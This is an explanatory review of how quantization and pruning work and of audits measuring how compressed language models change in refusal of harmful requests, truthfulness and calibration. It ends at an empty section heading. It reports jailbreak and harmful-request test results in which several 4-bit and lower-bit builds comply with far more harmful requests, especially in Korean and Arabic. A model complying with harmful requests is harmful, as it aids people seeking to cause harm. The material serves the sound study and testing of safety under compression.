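# Effects of quantization and pruning on language model refusal, honesty and calibration

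## How models are compressed and what is measured afterwards

Compression makes a trained language model smaller or cheaper to run. The model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it multiplies with its input to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually release the weights at 16 bits each, and researchers compare compressed copies against this full-precision version. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Pruning sets some of them to zero or removes whole parts of the model. Both methods change the trained weights, so the compressed copy may behave differently.

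People compress models mainly to save memory. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits, while Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip has 192 GB of memory. Laptops have the same problem with much smaller models. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at just under 15 GiB in 16 bits and about 4.6 GiB in a common 4-bit format. The 4-bit version also ran faster on a server processor, at 5.1 tokens per second instead of 2.8. Compression is also quick. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reports that reducing a 13-billion-parameter model to 4 bits takes half an hour on one graphics card.

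Compression tends to come last, after the developer has trained the model, trained it further to refuse harmful requests, evaluated it and released it. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone are usually running a 4-bit copy rather than the version the developer evaluated, and that a third party often made the copy with a single command. Kaya offers no survey for this, but Kurt describes a similar practice around llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, where volunteers develop the formats and third parties convert the models. The developer's safety results then apply to the original model, and anyone who relies on them for the copy is assuming that they carry over.

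### Rounding the weights

Quantization can store the four weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70 in 4 bits each, as integers from −7 to 7. The weights share a scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, which maps the largest weight to 7. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer, then multiplies that integer by the scale when the model runs.

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
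|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Divided by 0.1 | 1.2 | −3.1 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Stored integer | 1 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Restored weight | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rounding error | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 | 0 |

The restored weight is $\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$, where $s$ is the scale. If all four inputs equal 1, the original weights produce 0.55 and the rounded ones 0.50. Each extra bit roughly halves the distance between neighbouring levels, which cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter. The errors are the same for every prompt, so weight 3 is always too low by 0.04. A quantized model is therefore the original plus a fixed pattern of errors, and the methods below differ largely in the pattern they produce.

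Round-to-nearest uses only the procedure in the table. Its weakness is the shared scale. If the 0.70 weight were 7.0, the scale would become 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Software therefore divides each weight matrix into groups, often of 32, 64 or 128 weights, and gives each group its own scale, so that a large weight reduces precision only within its group. The scales also take up space. Including them, each weight in Kaya's main 4-bit format takes up 4.5 bits with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

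Large values cause more trouble in the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that in models with about 6.7 billion or more parameters, a few activation dimensions hold extreme values in every layer. Their method rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights, but it multiplies the outlier dimensions (about 0.1% of the total) in 16 bits. This halves the memory the model needs. In a 13-billion-parameter model, 8-bit rounding with one scale per matrix raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() left it at 12.45.

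NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, uses unevenly spaced levels. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, derived the 16 levels from the quantiles of a normal distribution. The levels are closer together near zero, and each should receive about the same number of weights. NF4 uses blocks of 64 weights, and an optional second round of quantization reduces the storage for the scales from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, note that LLM.int8() and NF4 are the default in evaluation code that relies on Hugging Face's Transformers library, because both are built into it.

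*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) keeps the even grid but chooses each weight's place on it more carefully. It runs a small tuning sample of text through the model and, layer by layer, looks for the rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that minimise $\|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2$, the squared change in the layer's output on that sample. After rounding each column of weights, it adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. For example, suppose the inputs to weights 1 and 3 are always equal. Rounding weight 1 from 0.12 to 0.1 loses 0.02, so GPTQ adds 0.02 to weight 3, raising it from 0.04 to 0.06, which rounds to 0.1 instead of 0. Together the two weights now contribute 0.2 per unit of input, compared with 0.16 in the original and 0.1 under round-to-nearest.

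AWQ also uses a tuning sample, but only to identify the important weights. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations in 16 bits brought it down to 11.39, while keeping those with the largest weights brought it down only to 22.37. Mixed precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. Doubling weight 3 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. With its input halved, it acts as 0.05, an error of +0.01 compared with −0.04 under round-to-nearest. If the factor is too large, the scaled weight exceeds the others in its group and increases the rounding step they share. In OPT-6.7B, a factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92 and a factor of 4 gave 12.36.

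llama.cpp uses GGUF files, and the digit in a format's name is its nominal number of bits per weight. Q8_0 and Q4_0 round weights in blocks of 32 with one scale per block, and Q4_1 adds an offset for blocks that are not centred on zero. The newer K formats, from Q6_K down to Q2_K, group 256 weights into a super-block, split it into smaller blocks and quantize the scales of those blocks too. A final S, M or L marks a small, medium or large variant. The names are only a rough guide to size. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, whereas Kaya's Q4_K_M files came to 5.0. Kurt compared thirteen formats, not including Q2_K, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows seven of them, and its last column averages scores for mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

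| Format | Reduction in file size | Perplexity | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | none | 7.32 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 7.33 | 69.4 |
| Q6_K | 59% | 7.35 | 69.2 |
| Q5_K_M | 64% | 7.40 | 69.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 7.56 | 69.2 |
| Q4_0 | 71% | 7.74 | 68.0 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 7.96 | 68.1 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 8.96 | 65.5 |

Q4_K_M loses almost nothing on these measures. The two 3-bit builds (compressed copies of the model) differ by more than two and a half points though they are close in size, so the bit count alone describes a build poorly.

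MXFP4, an Open Compute Project standard, uses 4-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers. Each code stands for 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *QATFactory*). With a scale of 1/8, the four example weights become 0.125, −0.25, 0.0625 and 0.75. The errors are +0.005, +0.06, +0.0225 and +0.05, a very different pattern from the one in the first table. Nvidia's rival format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 weights and finer scales. Both formats are meant for chips that do arithmetic in 4 bits, so the activations are rounded too, which does much more damage than rounding the weights alone. Round-to-nearest lowered Qwen3.5-9B's mean score on eight benchmarks from 71.7 to 65.4 in NVFP4 and to 44.3 in MXFP4.

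Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to rounding. On each forward pass, the training software rounds the weights exactly as the deployed format will. It then updates a 16-bit copy of the weights, computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, because rounding has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues trained the rounded Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the original model's output probabilities, which raised the MXFP4 score to 66.0. A model produced this way has been trained further as well as rounded, and either could change its behavior.

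The last target is the key-value cache, where a running model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With 128,000 tokens of context, the cache takes tens of gigabytes even for an 8-billion-parameter model, according to *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026). Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *FlagRot* that 2-bit codes could shrink it about sixfold. Keys contain large outliers in fixed channels, while values vary more mildly, so methods such as KIVI and KVQuant quantize keys channel by channel and values token by token (*Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding*, 2026). Cache quantization leaves the weights unchanged, so a provider can switch it on without changing the model file, and someone who tests the file under other settings would not see the effect.

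### Removing weights and experts

The oldest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Removing half of the weights in the example would mean dropping 0.04 and 0.12. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that the large language model OPT-175B kept its accuracy only when magnitude pruning removed no more than 10% of its weights, and that the model collapsed when more than 30% were removed.

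Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, also take activations into account, since a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input over a tuning sample and deletes the weights with the lowest scores in each row of the matrix. For example, if a row has weights of size 0.12, 0.31, 0.04 and 0.70, and the first input has a norm of 10 while the others have a norm of 1, the scores are 1.2, 0.31, 0.04 and 0.70. To remove half the weights, Wanda deletes the second and third, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the first and third. Wanda does not adjust the remaining weights.

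When SparseGPT removes a weight, it adjusts others in the same row to keep the layer's output on the tuning sample close to the original. GPTQ makes the same kind of adjustment when it rounds a weight. Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of the largest open models of the time, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

Chips can't easily exploit scattered zeros, so the 2:4 pattern requires two of every four consecutive weights to be zero. Nvidia's chips have been able to skip those zeros since the Ampere generation, and *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that large matrix multiplications run nearly twice as fast. But the pattern restricts which weights can be deleted. Pruning half the weights of Llama-2-7B with Wanda lowered its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2% without the pattern and to 48.8% with it. The 70-billion-parameter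 version lost almost nothing without the pattern and about three points with it.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them. All the experts must be held in memory even though each token uses only some, so deleting whole experts is an attractive way to shrink the model. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, REAP, that deletes the experts with the lowest scores and lets the router choose among the rest. An expert's score is the average size of its output over the tokens in a tuning sample that reach it, weighted by how much the router relies on it. Removing half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, reduced accuracy on code generation by no more than 2%. The alternative is to merge similar experts. *Prune, Don't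 Merge* (2026) describes one such method, REAM, which keeps the highest-scoring experts as centres and groups the most similar of the others around them.

GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda, SparseGPT and REAP all depend on a tuning sample. Papers call this sample "calibration data", which is unrelated to the calibration of confidence discussed below. The sample is often small and generic. Sun and colleagues, for example, used 128 sequences from C4, a collection of web pages. Web pages differ greatly from conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, so a method that preserves what matters for the sample won't necessarily preserve refusal.

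### Refusal, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and over-refusal is declining harmless ones. Both should be reported, because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate. Definitions of refusal vary. Hong and colleagues count any reply outside the expected set, such as one that neither agrees nor disagrees with a stereotype, so a badly damaged model that produces nonsense appears to refuse more.

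An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. Suppose a model internally represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its answer is honest but false if it names Sydney. If it is told to mislead the user and names Canberra instead, the answer is true but dishonest. Compression could plausibly affect truthfulness or honesty without affecting the other. Rounding might degrade a stored fact, so that an honest model starts to give wrong answers, or it might leave the stored facts intact and weaken the model's tendency to report them.

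Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model can become less accurate and stay well calibrated if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

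### Test sets and flipped answers

Most evaluations of compressed models have not tested any of these behaviours. Hong and colleagues list perplexity and accuracy on standard question sets as the common measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a reference text. The 16-bit model in Kurt's table has a perplexity of 7.32, so its uncertainty about each token is on average about that of an even choice among seven tokens. Because perplexity is an average over ordinary text, it can miss considerable differences between models. Three of Kurt's 5-bit builds have the same perplexity, 7.43, but score 79.1, 78.5 and 75.7 on a test of school mathematics.

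For the behaviours themselves, researchers mostly turn to a few public test sets:

- AdvBench contains 520 short, direct harmful instructions and serves to measure refusal.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.
- WildJailbreak wraps harmful requests in tricks that real users have tried, and includes 210 harmless requests in the same style.
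- TruthfulQA asks questions to which a popular misconception supplies a tempting false answer.
- HaluEval, in the form that Abbas and colleagues use, offers a correct answer and a made-up one, and the model has to pick.
- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups, many of which the accompanying text leaves open, so that "unknown" is the right answer.

In their multiple-choice forms, TruthfulQA and HaluEval measure which of the given answers a model selects, and this may differ from what it would write without options to choose from. Both compare answers with the facts rather than with the model's own representation of the facts, so neither measures honesty.

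Suppose a full-precision model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts. Its compressed copy complies with 6 of those 80 and refuses 4 of the 20 that the original complied with. Each of these 10 changes is a flip. Churn is the share of prompts that flip in either direction, which is 10% here. The net shift is the change in the refusal rate after opposite flips cancel. The rate falls from 80% to 78%, so the net shift is −2 percentage points.

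In real results too, many labels can change while the overall rate barely moves. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to harmful requests, let three small chat models continue, and had a judge (another language model) label the results. Going from full precision to 8 bits changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. In other cases most flips go in one direction. When Abbas and colleagues quantized SmolLM2-1.7B to NF4, 28.1% of the AdvBench prompts flipped and the share not refused rose by 18.5 points, or roughly five flips away from refusal for every one towards it.

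## Benchmark audits of refusal in quantized models

A benchmark audit gives a full-precision model and its quantized copies the same prompts and compares their scores. Published results range from no change in refusal to a fall of 68 percentage points, and both extremes come from 4-bit models.

### The 2024 audits

The first broad audits tested Meta's Llama-2 and its close relatives, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Hong and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama. They used the DecodingTrust benchmark, which scores eight dimensions of trustworthiness from 0 to 100: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness to unusual or hostile input. They also tested the models on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

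At 8 bits, scores fell by less than 3 points on every measure. For lower precision, Hong and colleagues concentrated on the Llama-2 chat model, which they quantized with GPTQ and AWQ, repeating each build with three different tuning samples. At 4 bits, the model lost no more than 5 points on any dimension. At 3 bits, AWQ lost about 3 points on MMLU and about 10 on fairness, its worst result. GPTQ at 3 bits lost about 8 points on MMLU, about 30 on robustness to unfamiliar inputs and about 50 on toxicity.

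The toxicity test comes closest to measuring refusal in this audit. The system prompt instructed the model to avoid toxic content. The denser versions responded to between 10% and 60% of the prompts, while the 3-bit GPTQ build responded to 80%. Hong and colleagues suspect that this build had become worse at following instructions in general, because it also stopped answering in the requested format, writing "neg" for "negative" or nothing at all.

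Some scores improved, but not always because the model behaved better. On ethics, which tests whether a model recognises immoral actions, the chat model's score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 62.8 with 4-bit AWQ, partly because the quantized models answered questions that the original had declined. The 8-bit build scored better on fairness but was of little use on that test because it declined more than half of the questions. With 4-bit GPTQ, tuning on a different random sample of web text could change the scores for fairness, ethics and robustness to misleading examples by more than 5 points.

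In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 and Tülu-2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made 35 compressed copies of each model, mostly by pruning, and used classifiers to score the copies' output for toxicity and bias. The three quantization methods they tested (LLM.int8(), GPTQ and AWQ) mostly preserved the overall scores, but scores for particular groups changed. On BBQ, Llama-2-13B's bias score for questions about age rose by 9.4 points with LLM.int8() and 10.6 with AWQ, while its score for questions combining race and gender fell slightly.

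Low toxicity can also result from damage to the model. In the most heavily pruned models, toxicity dropped almost to zero because the output was no longer language, and the classifiers labelled it harmless. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting perplexity and safety together. In a milder example, the toxicity of their 4-bit AWQ copy of Tülu-2-7B hardly changed (0.10% to 0.08%), but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 5.93 to 3.43.

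Neither audit used refusal of plainly harmful requests as its main measure. Later audits did, and also covered smaller and newer models and the GGUF formats that people run on laptops. The finding that 8-bit quantization is usually harmless has held up, but the reassuring result for 4-bit quantization has not held up for every model.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews research that, by 2025, had reached conflicting conclusions about how quantization affects safety. Some audits found that moderate quantization made models harder to jailbreak, or trick into complying. Another found that GPTQ and AWQ made models more resistant to attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to direct attacks. Results were more consistent for quantization-aware training, which tended to weaken safety more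 than quantizing a model after training. This fits a broader pattern in which even harmless further training can weaken refusal.

*Q-resafe* (2025), an audit of Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-7B, also tested the settings used to generate text. For these tests, it drew 49 replies to each request, varying the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token) and the rules for which tokens are eligible. In one example, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe reply into a harmful one. An audit with one reply per prompt would have recorded only one of these outcomes.

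### Broken builds and other languages

Al Hakim and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five quantization methods. GPTQ and AWQ stored the weights in 4 bits. The other three used 8 bits for both weights and activations: LLM.int8(), the floating-point format FP8, and SmoothQuant, which makes the activations easier to round but the weights harder.

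Gemma-7B quantized with SmoothQuant gave invalid or irrelevant replies throughout, which Al Hakim and colleagues attribute to spikes in the activations of models with this kind of architecture. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, the judge could label a reply safe, unsafe or invalid, and the share of safe replies to English requests fell from 92.9% to 0%. Results for Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, two other sets of harmful requests, are reported as attack success, the share of requests that receive a harmful reply. Attack success rose from 5.4% to 100% on Do-Not-Answer and from 9.3% to 100% on HEx-PHI. These two increases are misleading if taken at face value, because they imply that the model helped with every harmful request when its replies were too broken to help with any.

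The same failure can count as a successful attack here, as harmless text in Xu and colleagues' toxicity scores, and as a refusal under Hong and colleagues' definition. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded this build from the rest of their analysis. A build with perhaps only a tenth of its replies invalid would be much harder to spot and could shift a refusal rate in either direction.

The other builds changed little in English. Neither 4-bit method raised attack success by more than 2.9 points on Do-Not-Answer or HEx-PHI. The larger losses were in Korean and Arabic, as the shares of safe replies on MultiJail show:

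| Model | Weights | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Full precision | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full precision | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full precision | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
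| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

GPTQ halved Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies in Arabic while lowering the English figure by less than 5 points. An English-only audit would have missed most of this decline. The table doesn't show whether the remaining replies were harmful or merely invalid, and Llama-3.1-8B's Korean score is so low at full precision that poor Korean could partly explain it.

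For the same GPTQ build, the measured effect of quantization depended heavily on the form of the test. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, while its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Quantization barely changed how the model answered harmful requests in English, even though it made the model much worse at picking the right option.

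Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which compute activation scales while the model runs, are more stable than static ones, which fix everything in advance. The dynamic methods FP8 and LLM.int8() stayed within about 1 point of full precision in English and 4 in Arabic. But bit width explains most of the pattern at least as well, since both of these methods use 8 bits, while the static methods GPTQ and AWQ use 4. SmoothQuant, the only static 8-bit method, was almost as stable as the dynamic ones on Llama and Qwen.

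### Text quality and refusal in 51 combinations

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests the common practice of taking good-looking text from a quantized model as a sign that nothing important has changed. It covers six models: Llama-3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Each model has up to seven GGUF levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K. Five AWQ and six GPTQ builds bring the total to 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines. The baseline for the two 7B models is the Q8_0 build, so their results describe the effect of going from 8 bits to fewer.

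Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference text using a language model's representations of the words, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the two share, and a coherence score. The safety tests were AdvBench, TruthfulQA, BBQ and a set of jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar then calculated the correlation between each quality metric and each safety metric across each model's formats. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For instance, BERTScore correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three.

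This result is weaker than it sounds. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative by chance, like a coin toss. All six models would share the same sign only once in 32 tries, so on average about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. The result is good evidence that quality does not reliably track refusal, but weak evidence that the relationship really runs in opposite directions in different models. Kadadekar treats it only as a screen.

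In nine individual builds, refusal fell by at least 10 points while BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points or rose. In a tenth build, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, refusal also fell by at least 10 points, but BERTScore fell by slightly more than 2.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
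| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Anyone who tested quality first, and safety only if something looked wrong, could have approved all ten builds. Seven of the ten are AWQ or GPTQ builds, and the whole set contains only eleven of those. By contrast, Kadadekar reports that no Q4_K_M build changed the refusal rate by more than 2.73 points.

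These two findings use different measures of refusal. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from a research project working with the same 51 combinations, gives refusal rates from a keyword rule, which looks for about 15 typical refusal phrases, and from a judge model. The losses in the table above match the keyword rule, whereas the 2.73 points come from the judge. Both rates for the four smaller models appear below, with the keyword rate first.

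| Model | Full precision | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 / 100 | 90.5 / 99.5 | 31.8 / 62.6 | 25.5 / 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 / 100 | 66.4 / 100 | 53.6 / 77.3 | 55.5 / 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 90.5 | 59.5 / 75.5 | 36.4 / 62.3 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6 / 70.0 | 55.0 / 72.7 | no build | 3.2 / 41.9 |

The keyword rule misses refusals in unusual wording. By that rule, Llama-3.2-3B loses 10 points even in Q4_K_M, but by the judge's count it loses none. The largest Q4_K_M change by the judge's count, the 2.73 points, was an increase in Phi-2's refusals. The three GGUF builds among the ten also lose much less by the judge's count, and none would meet the 10-point threshold: Llama-3.2-1B loses 3.6 points in Q3_K_S instead of 13.6, and in Q2_K Qwen2.5-7B loses 3.7 and Mistral-7B 8.4.

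The AWQ and GPTQ losses shrink too, but they remain large. The Llama rows have a further problem because Banterhearts used two judges. Its row counts imply that one judge labelled the two Llama models' full-precision and GGUF replies, while the other labelled their AWQ and GPTQ replies. But the second judge, Gemma 3 12B, labelled all the replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and the AWQ and GPTQ losses on those models are still 16 to 30 points. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies, which did not change the classification of any of the ten builds.

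A more serious problem is that Banterhearts ran the GGUF builds, including the 16-bit baselines, in Ollama, a program for running models locally, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers. Every AWQ and GPTQ loss is therefore measured against a baseline that differs in both format and program. Chat models rely on special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and if the two programs inserted these differently, refusal could change even without rounding. Banterhearts states, however, that the prompt templates were the same. Running the refusal tests on the full-precision models in Transformers would show whether the choice of program affected the results, but none of the 51 combinations includes this test.

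It is also doubtful that the most striking builds kept their quality. Banterhearts explains the higher quality scores of the 1B Llama builds in two incompatible ways. The safety report attributes them to longer, more coherent text, which the builds write because they comply with harmful requests. *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers quality, attributes them to degenerate, repetitive output that happens to score well. The quality scores come from a separate set of samples, which counts against the first explanation. If the second is right, a person reading a few replies might well have noticed the damage that BERTScore missed. The practical warning about automatic scores still holds, but these builds would be poor examples of a model that works well and has lost only its refusals. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, whose quality scores barely moved, are better examples.

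The smaller losses are statistically uncertain. Banterhearts estimates that its refusal tests could reliably detect a change of 18.3 points, and five of the ten builds changed by less than that. Comparing the builds prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, since every build answered the same questions.

Kadadekar concludes that quality tests can't replace safety tests, and that conclusion stands even if the results hold up for only one or two of the ten builds. Banterhearts advises never using AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters. The data don't support a rule that broad, because they cover only one implementation of each method, at default settings, and the baseline used a different program.

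### Temperature and the key-value cache

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kadadekar, whose paper appeared the same month. Their factorial design combined nine instruction-tuned models from six families, three precision levels (full precision, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations, about 2,000 per configuration.

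In seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization left attack success unchanged or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. That model was already the weakest at full precision, so Prasad and Pal consider ordinary 4-bit quantization reasonable for models with strong safety training. One bad case is weak evidence for this rule, but the rule can be tested, because it implies that a model's refusal rate at full precision should predict whether quantization will make it less safe. Kadadekar's data don't fit that prediction well. At full precision, Llama-3.2-1B refused 93.6% of harmful requests by the keyword rule and 100% by the judge, yet its AWQ build was among the worst.

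Prasad and Pal see temperature as a greater risk than quantization. For vulnerable models, their measure of instability in safety decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, though average attack success often changed only modestly. The comparison is not quite like for like, because they judge quantization safe based on average attack success. Quantization can also change many individual decisions without changing the average, as it did in Kaya's 8-bit builds. Combining temperature and quantization usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes did less. On an index where zero means the combined damage equals that sum, the results ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

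In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized only the key-value cache of eleven instruction-tuned models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,894 prompts. In one low-bit setting, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Kadadekar describes the same blind spot with a different kind of quantization and a different measure of quality. The bit width at which refusal collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families, and no single setting was safe for all of them.

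### Why 4-bit results differ

At 8 bits the audits largely agree. Hong and colleagues found losses below 3 points, Kadadekar's Q8_0 builds changed judged refusal by at most 2.6 points, and Al Hakim and colleagues saw little change in English, apart from the broken Gemma build. Below 4 bits, damage is common but uneven. Judged refusal fell by no more than about 16 points in Kadadekar's Q2_K builds, far less than in the worst AWQ and GPTQ cases at 4 bits, so the number of bits cannot fully explain the damage. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, criticise audits that compare full precision with a single quantized version, because these cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden failure below some threshold. Kadadekar's GGUF levels allow that distinction. By the keyword rule, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B lose relatively little refusal down to Q3_K_S, then about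 50 points or more at Q2_K.

The quantization method doesn't explain the disagreement between audits either. Al Hakim et al. and Banterhearts both made 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B. In Al Hakim et al.'s audit, attack success on Do-Not-Answer rose from 3.2% to 3.6% with AWQ and 3.4% with GPTQ, and on HEx-PHI from 12.7% to 14.0% with AWQ and 15.0% with GPTQ. In Banterhearts's audit, the refusal rate under the keyword rule fell by 14 points with AWQ and 19 with GPTQ. The model, methods and nominal bit width are the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the scoring, the software, the tuning sample or the quantizer settings. Part of it may come from what the audits measure, since a vague reply that neither refuses nor helps lowers the refusal rate without raising attack success.

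Larger models seem to lose less refusal under quantization, at least within families. By the keyword rule, AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2's refusal rate by 62 and 68 points at 1 billion parameters, but by 23 and 21 at 3 billion. Qwen2.5's rate fell by 25 and 48 points at 1.5 billion and by 14 and 19 at 7 billion, although the smaller model was compared with a 16-bit baseline and the larger with an 8-bit one. Al Hakim and colleagues cite an earlier audit that also found larger models more consistent across methods. Kadadekar warns against extending the results to models of 13 or 70 billion parameters, let alone the largest commercial systems. The cache audit covered eleven models of up to 72 billion parameters, but cache quantization introduces different errors, and larger size did not make any setting universally safe there.

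Differences between test sets may explain as much of the disagreement among audits as differences between models do. Direct English requests, such as those in AdvBench, are the easiest to recognise as harmful, and a model that refuses nearly all of them may do so by a wide enough margin that some rounding error does not change its response. Korean and Arabic requests revealed losses in refusal that English ones did not. Kadadekar's test battery is in English only and uses one request per conversation, so it does not cover attacks spread over several turns.

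Even a much larger audit of this kind would leave the cause of a change uncertain. Most of these audits made only one build for each model and setting, but Hong and colleagues found that changing the tuning sample alone could shift some 4-bit GPTQ scores by more than 5 points. A 12-point loss could therefore come from AWQ itself or from one unlucky build. Researchers also can't tell from a comparison with the original model whether the damage to refusal is specific to rounding or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. This requires control models whose weights have been changed by a similar amount in some other way, so Kaya compares 4-bit quantization with matched perturbations.

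## How measurement choices change the reported effect

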